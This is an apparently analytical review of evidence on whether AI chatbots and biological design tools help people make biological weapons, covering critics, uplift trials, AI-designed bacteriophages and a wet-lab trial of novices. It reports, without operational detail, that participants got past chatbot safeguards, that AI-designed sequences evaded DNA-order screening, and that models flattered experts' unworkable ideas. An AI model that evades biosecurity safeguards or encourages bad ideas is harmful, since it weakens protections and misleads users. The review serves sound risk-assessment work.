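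### Hype and early regulation

Some critics object mainly to how people talk about the risk. *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons*, an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, cites headlines such as a Vox warning that ChatGPT could make bioterrorism "horrifyingly easy" and contrasts them with the record of biological attacks, which have been rare and mostly crude. It argues that the skill needed to handle living organisms, which change unpredictably, is a greater barrier than obtaining materials. According to the essay, AI as it existed then would probably not increase the use of biological weapons over the next few years.

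Some of the essay's evidence is now very old. It cites a British intelligence assessment from July 2023, well before models began to outscore virologists, that AI performed like an extremely junior analyst. The point about practical skill has held up better. The essay also warns against apathy, so it doesn't support ignoring the problem.

In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Al Mauroni grants that a model without safeguards could help someone handle and grow a pathogen, but he sees obtaining the right strain and spreading it effectively as the big obstacles. Critics disagree about which stage protects us. They could still be right that one does, but their disagreement is a reason to keep testing several stages.

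Mauroni also asks why a violent loner would bother with a pathogen when he could buy a rifle, and which terrorist group is trying to make such a weapon. He would rather spend the money on natural pandemics, which are much more probable. Most violent people probably would choose the rifle. But Amodei worries about the rare person who wants to kill more people than a rifle could, and Aum Shinrikyo shows that groups with that aim have existed.

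*The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* (2024), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, describes an "about-face" among experts who raised the alarm in 2023 but, after RAND and OpenAI ran their trials, concluded that chatbots added little. It argues that if governments had banned open-weight models in 2023, they would have stifled innovation without making anyone safer.

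This conclusion is stronger than the trials can support. ITIF quotes a commission set up by Congress as finding that chatbots do "not significantly increase the risk of the creation of a bioweapon", but the original sentence, which Peppin and colleagues quote more fully, begins "At this time". ITIF also includes Amodei's testimony to Congress among the supposedly mistaken early warnings, but his testimony was about the next few years, so a trial of GPT-4 couldn't refute it.

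ITIF's policy advice has held up better than its historical claims. It recommended that governments strengthen biosecurity rules that apply regardless of the technology an attacker uses, and even Amodei has come to share its doubts about early AI rules.

### Different critics, different claims

Peppin, Narayanan and Kapoor are scientific critics who dispute particular evidence, describe what better evidence would look like and allow that the risk could grow. They are also a fairly small group. Kapoor co-wrote the literature review, the marginal-risk test and *AI as Normal Technology*, so the three works shouldn't count as independent confirmations of one another.

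David Sacks objects mainly to regulation and to the people asking for it. He left his post as White House AI and crypto czar in March 2026 and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In September he told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned of extinction, was "orchestrated".

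Sacks doesn't object to the companies slowing down voluntarily, but he wants them to stop seeking an antitrust waiver and a government approval process, and says that product liability already disciplines them (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability works reasonably well for ordinary defects, but it is a weak protection against an attack that kills millions, since the damages could exceed everything the company owns and the victims would have to show that the chatbot made the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor, who share Sacks's dislike of restrictions on models, list uncertainty about causation among liability's limits.

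Bill Gates has joined those raising the alarm. He said in September that AI had crossed danger thresholds in biology and hacking early in 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *'The most dangerous thing'*). When Gates warned that AI could kill a billion people, David Sacks responded by questioning whether regulation could work (Terzo, 2026, *Silicon Valley Investor David Sacks Torched Bill Gates Over His Claim*). That may be a good question, but it doesn't address how dangerous AI is.

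Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work that underlies today's AI. He was Meta's chief AI scientist and now runs his own company, AMI Labs. Forlini reports that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and blames recent incidents of AI agents breaking into computer systems on poor design (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term" in an interview with Cerf (*Michael I. Jordan on AI*, 2026). Both men are well qualified to judge whether AI will escape control, but their claims don't address how much a chatbot helps a person who wants to make a weapon.

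LeCun addressed that question more directly in Seoul in October. According to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026), he said that, outside mathematics and software, current AI mostly reproduces existing human knowledge, and that developers can tune language models not to give dangerous answers. The second point is almost the opposite of Narayanan and Kapoor's view of refusals, and it does little to address the risk from open-weight models.

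Other critics think the talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) writes in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that AI carries many real risks and that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made things worse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't want the companies to police themselves. Unlike Sacks, these critics want more regulation. The scientific case against restricting models doesn't count against what they want. A reviewer for Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation.

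## The case that the danger is real but lies elsewhere

Some biosecurity specialists think AI could well contribute to a biological catastrophe, but doubt that a beginner with a chatbot will cause it. They worry more about scientists with some relevant training, state weapons programmes and biological design tools. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed in early 2026 said they worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices.

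Richard Moulange, who works on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, made this case in January 2026 on a podcast hosted by Robert Wiblin. He argued that AI companies had concentrated on testing novices partly because undergraduates are cheap and plentiful test subjects. Most of the resulting studies found little sign that AI meaningfully helped novices, while evidence was growing that it helps people with doctorates.

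### Why some training may matter

*Bio hazards* (2026), an Economist article, reports that Cassidy Nelson, CLTR's director of biosecurity policy, is particularly concerned about people with some expertise. She and Moulange are colleagues, so their agreement isn't independent, but the article describes her as one of many researchers with this concern.

One argument for this view is that beginners can't easily tell good advice from bad. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a George Mason University professor who recorded oral histories of Cold War weapons programmes, says in *Bio hazards* that people who need a model's help won't know when it is wrong. A trained biologist will catch some of the errors and can ask better questions, but may still be misled. Anthropic found that its models often encouraged experts who proposed unworkable ideas.

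Wiblin suggested picturing the chance of success as an S-shaped curve. People at the bottom fail however much coaching they get, people at the top succeed without it, and people in the middle gain the most. A standard formula for such a curve is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − d))

Here *s* is a person's skill and *d* is the difficulty of the task. Suppose a chatbot adds one unit to everyone's skill. With invented starting points, the formula gives:

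| Person | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Gain in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.25% | 0.67% | 0.42 | 2.7 |
| Some training | 38% | 62% | 24 | 1.6 |
| Leading expert | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The novice has the largest ratio, but the person with some training gains nearly 60 times as many percentage points. A study that reported only ratios could make novices look like the main beneficiaries.

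Who counts as "the middle" depends on the task. Wiblin pointed out that for a project at the edge of science, only a state programme might be close enough for AI to make the difference, while novices might gain the most from AI in the crudest attacks.

Nobody knows whether real people follow a curve like this, because by mid-2026 no published wet-lab trial had measured uplift for experts. Such a trial is hard to run because experts cost more to recruit than novices and differ more in what they already know, which makes randomly assigned groups harder to compare. The claim that trained people gain the most is plausible, but so far it rests on general reasoning and on written tasks that companies have set for experts.

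The law also limits what researchers can test. According to *Bio hazards*, anyone who built parts of a biological weapon just to measure uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons.

Novices can't be ignored either. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre, concluded in an early analysis that both novices and experts can cause biological harm without AI, and judged that novices were more likely to produce a known pathogen or toxin than a new one. It also warned that the belief alone that chatbots make biological weapons easier to produce could attract people who had assumed they couldn't produce them. If so, a chatbot that gave novices no useful help could still lead more of them to try, and loud warnings about chatbots might do the same.

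### State programmes

Moulange remains very worried about states. He cites US State Department assessments that Russia, Iran and North Korea pursue biological weapons, and says recent annual reports describe North Korea's capabilities as growing. He argues that AI could help a weapons programme make something worse than any natural disease, just as engineers have made materials much stronger than any found in nature.

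On the S-curve, a state that can already produce a known agent gains little from AI for that purpose. It could gain more on a weapon that nobody has made before. The state-linked cases among the five that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 suggest that state weapons programmes have some interest in commercial chatbots. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that users in those state-linked cases hid their countries.

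But denying a state's scientists a chatbot won't end its programme. The analysis that ScholarPeer reports proposes nine layers of defence and says that states mostly have to be deterred. Moulange's suggestions include better forensic methods for tracing an engineered pathogen to its maker, and vaccines that protect against whole families of viruses. Giving these vaccines to soldiers and essential workers in advance would make an attack less worthwhile.

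### Viruses designed by AI

The best-known evidence about biological design tools comes from researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, who used genome language models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people. These AI models learn patterns in genetic code much as a chatbot's model learns patterns in text. The researchers posted a preprint in September 2025, and *Science* published the study in August 2026.

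King, Driscoll and colleagues report 16 working viruses in *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*. They tested 285 designs, according to the account quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI Is Learning to Write Genetic Code*, so about one in 18 worked. Some attacked *E. coli* more effectively than ΦX174, the natural virus used as the template. CAS, a scientific information service, adds that a mixture of the new viruses cleared bacteria that had become resistant to the template, while a comparable mixture of natural viruses could not. That would be useful for treating some bacterial infections for which doctors are running out of drugs.

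The viruses were also very limited. *Is the age of generative biology here?* reports that none grew in a second laboratory strain of *E. coli*. Wong and Tee (2026) explain in *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* that the developers of Evo 2, one of the models, had left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data. But this precaution was voluntary, and the model is open for others to adapt.

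The headlines *This A.I. Just Created Viruses Not Found in Nature* (SEJ, 2026) and *Safety fears as scientists make first viruses designed by AI* (Sample, 2026) mention none of these limits. Both are defensible, though "created" credits the AI with work that people did in a laboratory. Neither mentions bacteria, so a reader could easily imagine a new human disease.

Critics dispute how new the viruses are. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, the pseudonymous blogger eukaryote (2026), who has some academic background in bacteriophages, argued in December that the model had essentially reworded a virus from its training data. The blogger compares it to a chatbot trained closely on *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner* that, when asked for a long poem about a man who kills an albatross, produces a slightly garbled version of Coleridge. This would show that the chatbot can reproduce the poem,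 but it would be far from showing that it can write poetry.

Other accounts support much of this. Pappas reports in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* that the new viruses are more than 90% similar to existing ones, and that designs closer to the template were more likely to work. The word "novel" appears in the title of the preprint, *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, but not in the title of the *Science* version. Scientists who reviewed the preprint for PREreview admired the laboratory work but complained that the preprint didn't compare the AI with simpler ways of varying a genome. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much the AI contributed. The reviewers declared ties to biotechnology companies, including one that uses generative AI.

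There is some basis for calling the viruses "novel", though. By some standards, a virus can be more than 90% identical to a known one and still count as a new species, and several of these viruses might qualify. The study shows that a model can make many changes across a small genome and sometimes leave it working, but not that a model can invent a virus unlike anything in nature. The blogger's objection is a good answer to people who claim that it does show this. The blogger still wants this kind of research to stop before it gets further.

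This result is a long way from a human pandemic. CAS notes that as genomes get longer, the number of designs researchers must build and test rises much faster than the cost of computing. Researchers could also easily see which of the 285 worked, because the hosts were bacteria in dishes. Allison Berke of the RAND Corporation told Pappas that researchers don't have a good sense of how quickly the models will improve, or of how a model's training data translate into what it can do. Leaving dangerous viruses out of the training data may therefore give more or less protection than it appears to.

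### Toxic molecules and DNA orders

The same articles often cite a 2022 study in which drug-discovery researchers showed that an AI built to find medicines could instead propose poisonous chemicals. It produced about 40,000 candidates in six hours, all as computer designs, and the researchers made none of them. The Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review put the number in a 2026 headline about the day AI gives birth to bioweapons. But a toxic chemical can't spread from person to person, and a long list of candidates doesn't help anyone make or deliver one. The study is a fair warning that tools for medicine are dual use, but it provides very little evidence about pandemics and none about chatbots.

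Microsoft's 2025 study of DNA screening matters more in practice. The company's researchers used AI to design about 76,000 altered versions of hazardous sequences, and the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders missed some of them. Patches then largely fixed the problem.

The researchers never made the sequences to test whether they worked. According to *Bio hazards*, they had been warned that doing so might look like developing bioweapons. The designs were for toxic proteins, which Pappas points out are simpler than whole viral genomes. So the study found a weakness in the screening but didn't establish how many of the designs were dangerous. The episode is one of the more encouraging in this debate because the people who found the problem helped fix it before anyone is known to have exploited it, although the patches do nothing about suppliers who don't screen at all.

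### What this means for everyday products

Even if the main danger comes from trained people rather than novices, it still applies to consumer chatbots, because trained people use them too. A virologist who wants to cause harm can buy the same subscription as anyone else. If trained people gain the most from chatbots, tests on novices understate the product's risk.

Whether novices account for most of the risk depends on how many of them would attempt an attack. With the invented figures in the table, they add more to the total than trained people only if would-be attackers who are novices outnumber trained ones by nearly 60 to one. That is possible, since most people aren't biologists and, as Amodei argues, those who are usually have a lot to lose. Steph Batalis of CSET told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all, too few to show whether a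 lack of knowledge is what holds attackers back.

Trained users are also harder for safeguards to deal with, because a professional's harmful question may look just like a colleague's legitimate one.

The argument about design tools, by contrast, should lower the estimates of anyone who had counted the bacteriophages, the toxic molecules or the Microsoft study as evidence that ChatGPT is dangerous, since all three involved specialists using specialist tools. A Transformer journalist with a doctorate in neuroscience looked up a protein in the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting protein structures, and couldn't make much sense of the results. Moulange says that most specialist biological tools are already fully open, so restricting chatbots would not make those tools less available.

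That separation may not last. Moulange expects people to send their biology questions to AI agents, which will run the specialist tools and explain the results in plain language. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University who works on biosecurity, told Pappas that future agents might coach non-experts in biological design. In early 2026 general models were still poor at some of this work. Transformer reports that when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 and other models, none could reliably design DNA that would both function and escape screening. Newer models may do better, and a consumer product that could operate design tools well would carry the same risks as those tools.

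Anthropic and OpenAI have both launched products for the life sciences. Teran, writing for NTI, says this concentrates advanced abilities in programmes where the company controls who gets access. This keeps the strongest biology help away from the general public, but it relies on vetting, which is weakest against a trusted insider. Moulange's example of a highly capable individual is Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the anthrax letters. He worked at the leading US biodefence laboratory and would probably have been approved easily.

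## Does a chatbot give more than a search engine?

A chatbot now gives more help than a search engine on written tasks. In the first controlled tests, which used models from 2023, people with a chatbot did about as well as people with only the internet. In tests since 2025, people with a chatbot have done much better at answering hard biology questions, and trained biologists have written better laboratory protocols with one. But in Anthropic's trials of two of its 2026 models, every plan for an attack still had critical gaps. All these tests took place at a desk, unlike the laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which randomised 153 people.

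### Two trials of models from 2023

In the RAND Corporation study *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked 12 teams of three researchers to play attackers and write a plan for a biological attack. They gave each of four invented scenarios to three teams, one with only the internet and two that also had a chatbot. The teams had up to seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

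Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). A plan's overall score was the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores, which limits how much a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other. A plan with a 9 and a 1, for example, gets √(9 × 1) = 3, where an ordinary average would give it 5.

The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the chatbot teams 3.30. If chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). No plan scored near 7, where the "satisfactory" range began.

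But twelve teams is a very small sample. A rough calculation from their scores gives a 95% interval for the effect of using a chatbot, from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. Discussion among the expert graders also lowered the average plan's score by more than half a point, a larger change than the chatbots made.

The teams' abilities seem to have mattered most. Mouton and colleagues added two teams with little knowledge of biology or language models, which scored 2.12 and 1.25. A third added team, skilled with chatbots but not in biology, scored 5.24, the best of all, though its plan skipped the discussion that lowered the other teams' scores. The researchers attributed its success to careful reading of scientific papers. All three added teams had a chatbot and none had an internet-only counterpart, so we can't tell from their scores whether chatbots help novices.

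The chatbots also had their safeguards on, and one refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google. The trial was therefore a reasonable test of what a customer could get in the summer of 2023, though it was a poor measure of what the models knew. Mouton and colleagues wrote that they had not measured how far the models were from being able to help.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial of individuals. Fifty participants had doctorates in biology and laboratory experience, and 50 were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and OpenAI randomly chose half of each group to have GPT-4 as well. Participants completed five written tasks, one for each stage from the first idea to release. Each task concerned a different organism so that the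 answers could not be combined into a usable plan. Graders who didn't know which participants had GPT-4 scored the answers out of 10.

With GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, and completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41. None of these gains was statistically significant at the threshold OpenAI used, which was stricter than the usual 5%. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 possible comparisons, so at the 5% threshold chance alone would produce two or three false positives. According to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only that measure.

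The stricter threshold is standard practice and suits a researcher who wants to avoid reporting an effect that isn't real. But as OpenAI pointed out, a company looking for early signs of danger has more to fear from missing a real effect. The result is probably best read as a small gain of unknown importance.

The trial can't show whether the experts gained more because trained people benefit most from AI or because their version of GPT-4 had fewer safeguards. The experts used a special version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary one and spent some of their time struggling with its refusals. The trial was also short, with participants typically finishing all five tasks in about three hours, and GPT-4 couldn't browse the web.

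### An exam for virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety introduced in 2025, measures what a model knows rather than what a person can do with it. Its 322 questions are mostly about troubleshooting virology experiments. Expert virologists, who could use the internet but not chatbots, averaged about 22%. The leading model at the time outscored 94% of them, even in their own specialisms (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*).

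The average score of 22% understates how much the virologists knew. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and a person gets credit only for picking all the correct ones and no others. A virologist who judged each statement correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, would get a five-statement question right only 22% of the time (0.74⁵).

Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57% on the same test in April 2026. On the same assumptions, it would judge 89% of statements correctly, so it would be wrong about one in nine, compared with roughly one in four for the virologist. That is still a big difference, but it is less dramatic than the gap between their scores of 57% and 22%.

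Newer models don't always score higher. Anthropic reported 50% for Claude Opus 4.7, 47% for the later Opus 4.8 and 56% for Mythos 5. All three scores are far above the expert average, so there is little doubt that current models have a great deal of specialist knowledge. Only a test with novices can show whether they can get that knowledge from a model.

### Novices with several chatbots

Zhang and colleagues ran such a test on eight sets of biology tasks. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as film, psychology and English literature answered the written questions over two months. They used only the internet for some questions and could also use chatbots for others. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, worked on long coding problems. Most of them did one problem, either with AI or without it. The chatbots included OpenAI's o3, Google's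 Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which was added partway through.

After statistical adjustment, accuracy was just over 17% for novices with chatbots and about 5% for novices without, a difference of about three and a half times. The headline result, that novices with chatbots were "4.16× more accurate" (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds, meaning right answers divided by wrong ones. Novices without chatbots gave about one right answer for every 19 wrong, while those with chatbots gave about one for every five, so their odds were roughly four times as high.

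The change in odds and the change in accuracy differ modestly here because the scores are low, but the gap grows as scores rise. If a person's score rises from 50% to 80%, their odds of a correct answer quadruple, but they are only 1.6 times as accurate.

In the results for four of the tasks, as in the invented S-curve figures, the largest ratio and the largest gain fall in different rows:

| Task | Internet only | With chatbots | Ratio of scores | Gain in percentage points | Experts |
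|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 22.6 | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 30.9 | 31.0% |
| DNA fragment coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | 61.1 | not tested |
| Long-form virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 | −4.8 | not tested |

Ratios alone can mislead. The virology test has the largest ratio, yet novices with chatbots answered only 27.7% of its questions correctly. The coding task has a smaller ratio but a far larger gain. Scores alone can mislead too, because that 27.7% is higher than the experts' score, and novices without AI got almost nothing right.

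Even the ratio depends on whether one counts questions or statements. If the virology questions again have five statements each, a score of 5.1% corresponds to judging 55% of statements correctly, barely better than chance, and 27.7% corresponds to 77%. The novices' higher score is then 5.4 times the lower one when counting questions, but 1.4 times when counting statements.

Novices with chatbots outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The comparison wasn't equal, because novices had up to an hour and a half for each question on those three tests and experts had 15 to 30 minutes. On the fourth, a molecular biology test, experts scored 32.5% and novices scored 25.3%.

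The chatbots often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, nearly twice the score of novices using chatbots. On LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, it scored 61%, compared with 42% for the novices. So a model's own score can greatly overstate what a beginner will get out of it. It also means beginners could gain more from the same models by learning when to trust them.

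People with chatbots clearly beat the models alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. But some participants had found the exact questions online, and Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data for the exam early.

The last row of the table, the long-form virology task, may be the most informative. Chatbots brought no benefit there, but the researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper. They suspect that this made the task more about reading than searching for information. If they are right, much of a chatbot's benefit comes from finding the right source and making sense of it. But this result is weaker than the others, because the researchers also left out part of the instructions by mistake and some models refused to answer.

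The study's main weakness is that only ten people took the written tests. They answered many questions, which makes the average more precise for those ten, but they can't represent novices in general. Some of the researchers worked for SecureBio, which helped to build the virology test. Chatbots improved people's accuracy, but the people using them were overconfident. When they said they were completely certain, their average score was about 45%.

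### Biologists writing protocols and plans

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials that tested whole plans, because an attacker needs more than answers to separate questions. Participants had up to two days to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. People with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors than people with only the internet.

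Anthropic presents this as an update to RAND's result because the task was similar and the model was newer. The newer model probably explains a lot of the difference. But only RAND's chatbots could refuse requests, so the two trials don't show how much of the change came from better models. The groups were also small, with eight to ten people each, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). That survey of seven AI companies listed no comparable trial for the other six as of July 2025, though it evidently didn't count OpenAI's study of GPT-4.

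In Anthropic's later trials, biologists with doctorates but no experience of weapons work had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recreating a virus already described in print. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

Ten biologists using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures in their protocols. Another ten averaged 6.6 with Opus 4.6, and 12 averaged 4.3 with Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the six biologists who had only the internet. Nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical failures.

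Because a single failure ruins a protocol, even a modest drop in the average, from 6.6 failures to 4.3, can make a flawless protocol much more likely. Suppose, very roughly, that each of the 18 points fails independently and with equal probability. At an average of 6.6 failures, about one protocol in 3,700 would have none, and at 4.3, about one in 140. Anthropic had said beforehand that it would treat an average below 1.8 as notable, and at 1.8 about one protocol in seven would have no failures. The chance of a flawless protocol can therefore stay negligible for several generations of models and then rise quickly.

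These figures illustrate the pattern but are not estimates of the risk, because real failures are not independent. A biologist who misunderstands one step may well get the next one wrong too. A flawless protocol also doesn't guarantee success, and Anthropic stresses that this kind of work is difficult even for experts.

In a separate trial of Mythos Preview, ten biologists with doctorates wrote detailed plans for a catastrophe. Graders judged that no plan both relied heavily on the model's help and was likely to succeed, and even the best had technical gaps. The results were similar to those for earlier models. Anthropic reports no comparison group that used only the internet, so how much the model helped is the graders' impression rather than a measured difference.

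Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to work with Mythos Preview and rate its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. Several thought the model helped most where the user knew least, but one of them warned that they might have this impression because people can't spot errors outside their own field. That is a good reason to distrust novices' accounts of how much a chatbot helped them.

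In June 2026 Anthropic published results for Mythos 5. Five teams, each with a biologist, someone with operational experience and a practised user of language models, used the model to plan a biological catastrophe. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. In a chemical trial, seven chemists with the model did significantly better than three with only the internet. With so few people in the internet-only group, one unusually weak chemist could have lowered its average a lot.

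The result that Anthropic considered its strongest sign of danger from experts came from a beneficial exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to work out how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalists' pairs beat all the specialists' pairs, and Anthropic took this to suggest that Mythos 5 "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge".

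That may be true, but six pairs are too few to establish it. If all six were equally good, generalists would still take the top two places by chance one time in five. Every pair used the model, so the exercise can't show how big the specialists' advantage would have been without it. Graders estimated that the strategies would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. If that is even roughly right, the time saved is a more impressive finding than the ranking.

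### How much a score can prove

A knowledge test is better at ruling danger out than at proving it. A model that knows no virology can't guide anyone through it. Anthropic's view is that a model can help people make known weapons only if it can combine published knowledge and guide people as a typical expert would. A model that passes the test meets this condition, but its users may still fail to make a weapon for other reasons.

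Models now pass these tests, so the tests can no longer rule out danger. Researchers call a test saturated once models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Anthropic omitted tests that Opus 4.5 had already saturated from its Mythos Preview assessment. Models can still score higher on the virology test, but Anthropic's warning level for it is the experts' average of 22.1%, and its recent models score more than twice that. A score above the warning level was news in 2025 but is no longer very informative.

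Low scores also need careful interpretation. In part of their study, Zhang and colleagues scored a model's refusal to answer as zero. That is sensible for measuring a product with its safeguards on, but a refusal is not evidence that the model lacked the information.

Benchmarks also need questions whose answers are already known, whereas a real project involves problems that nobody has met before. Published questions can end up in a model's training data, so some tests use unpublished material. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics gave Mythos Preview unpublished data on genetic sequences and compared its work with that of 57 leading people in the field. Anthropic reports that the model's average was in the top quarter. This is good evidence of a real skill, but designing sequences is specialist work, so the result has little bearing on what a novice could do.

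Scores also depend on how answers are marked. On one long virology task, Opus 4.6 scored 79%, Mythos Preview 81% and Mythos 5 77%, below the 80% that Anthropic treats as notable. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers that skipped small steps the marking scheme rewarded, and did not think the model had become less capable. That seems reasonable, but then small rises may not show greater capability either. In 2024, OpenAI had noted that GPT-4's long answers might explain some of its users' gains in completeness.

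For consumer products, the most important question is whether the safeguards were on during testing. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) said Opus 4.6 had high levels of biological and chemical knowledge but, taking its safeguards into account, rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible". Anthropic later gave Mythos Preview the same rating. Mythos's high scores in dangerous biology show what Fable's safeguards have to block.

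Zhang and colleagues did test models with safeguards, and concluded that the safeguards hardly reduce misuse. They report that 89.6% of participants with chatbots gave no indication of difficulty in getting past them. The finding is worrying, but not mentioning a difficulty is weaker evidence than reporting that there was none. The participants were also answering exam questions, which a filter may be less likely to block than a plan for an attack. Only 11% of them used Opus 4, the one Claude model in the study with Anthropic's stricter protections.

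Larger trials would settle some of these arguments. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of how Anthropic judged that model's chemical and biological risks, calls for more extensive testing with people and for independent risk assessments. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 practitioners about such trials. The solutions they describe include standard libraries of tasks, which would make models and companies easier to compare.

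Researchers running larger trials would still have to decide what to compare a chatbot with, and that choice is getting harder. Search engines now answer questions with AI, so Zhang and colleagues had to tell their internet-only participants to avoid Google's AI summaries. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023. That comparison shows how much AI has added since then, but not how much safer the world would be if one company restricted its chatbot while people could still switch to another.

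## Does help on a screen carry over to the laboratory?

In the largest laboratory trial so far, chatbots gave novices far less help than they give people answering questions at a desk. Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the main set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 people who had only the internet. These numbers are too small to show that chatbots are useless in a laboratory, but they make a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely.

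A later study of the participants' notebooks changed the explanation for the results on one of the hardest tasks. It found that many people had gone wrong before they started the practical work, and that the chatbots had often given them bad advice. New models can correct bad advice much more easily than they can make up for a person's poor manual skills.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial from June to August 2025 and published it as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. None of the 153 participants had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant kinds of laboratory work. About four in five were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so most of them knew some science.

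The researchers gave all participants four hours of training in using chatbots, then randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use search engines, videos and scientific papers. One group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The trial therefore tested more help than an ordinary customer would get from the same models.

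Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Nobody told them which procedures to follow or how to use the equipment, but they could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The five tasks resembled steps in building a virus from its genetic code, but used a harmless virus that can't copy itself. Three of them were "core" tasks, and before the trial began the researchers registered success at all three as their main measure. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates:

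| Task | Internet only | Internet and chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up: measuring liquids | 78% | 82% |
| Core: cell culture | 55% | 69% |
| Core: assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Core: producing the harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| Extension: measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% |

The rates in the last row are higher than they would be if success at one task were unrelated to success at another. Multiplying the three core rates would then give about 1% for the internet-only group and 2% for the chatbot group. One reason for the difference is that people had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt the virus. Another is probably that the same able people did well at several tasks. In the internet-only group, people who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at cell culture. The failure of the average novice is therefore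 only limited reassurance about the most talented novices.

### What the main result leaves open

The risk ratio is the success rate with chatbots divided by the rate without them:

(4 ÷ 77) / (5 ÷ 76) = 5.2% / 6.6% ≈ 0.79

People with chatbots were about a fifth less likely to succeed, but with so few successes, the difference could easily be due to luck. If one more person with chatbots had succeeded, and one fewer without them, the ratio would have been 1.23.

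The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is roughly the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. If 6.6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, the success rate with chatbots could be anywhere from about 1.6% to about 17%. Chatbots may have reduced novices' chances of success, left them unchanged or more than doubled them.

The interval is evidence against a fivefold or tenfold benefit, but much weaker evidence against Amodei's claim that AI was perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success. A doubling is well inside the interval, and a tripling is only slightly outside it.

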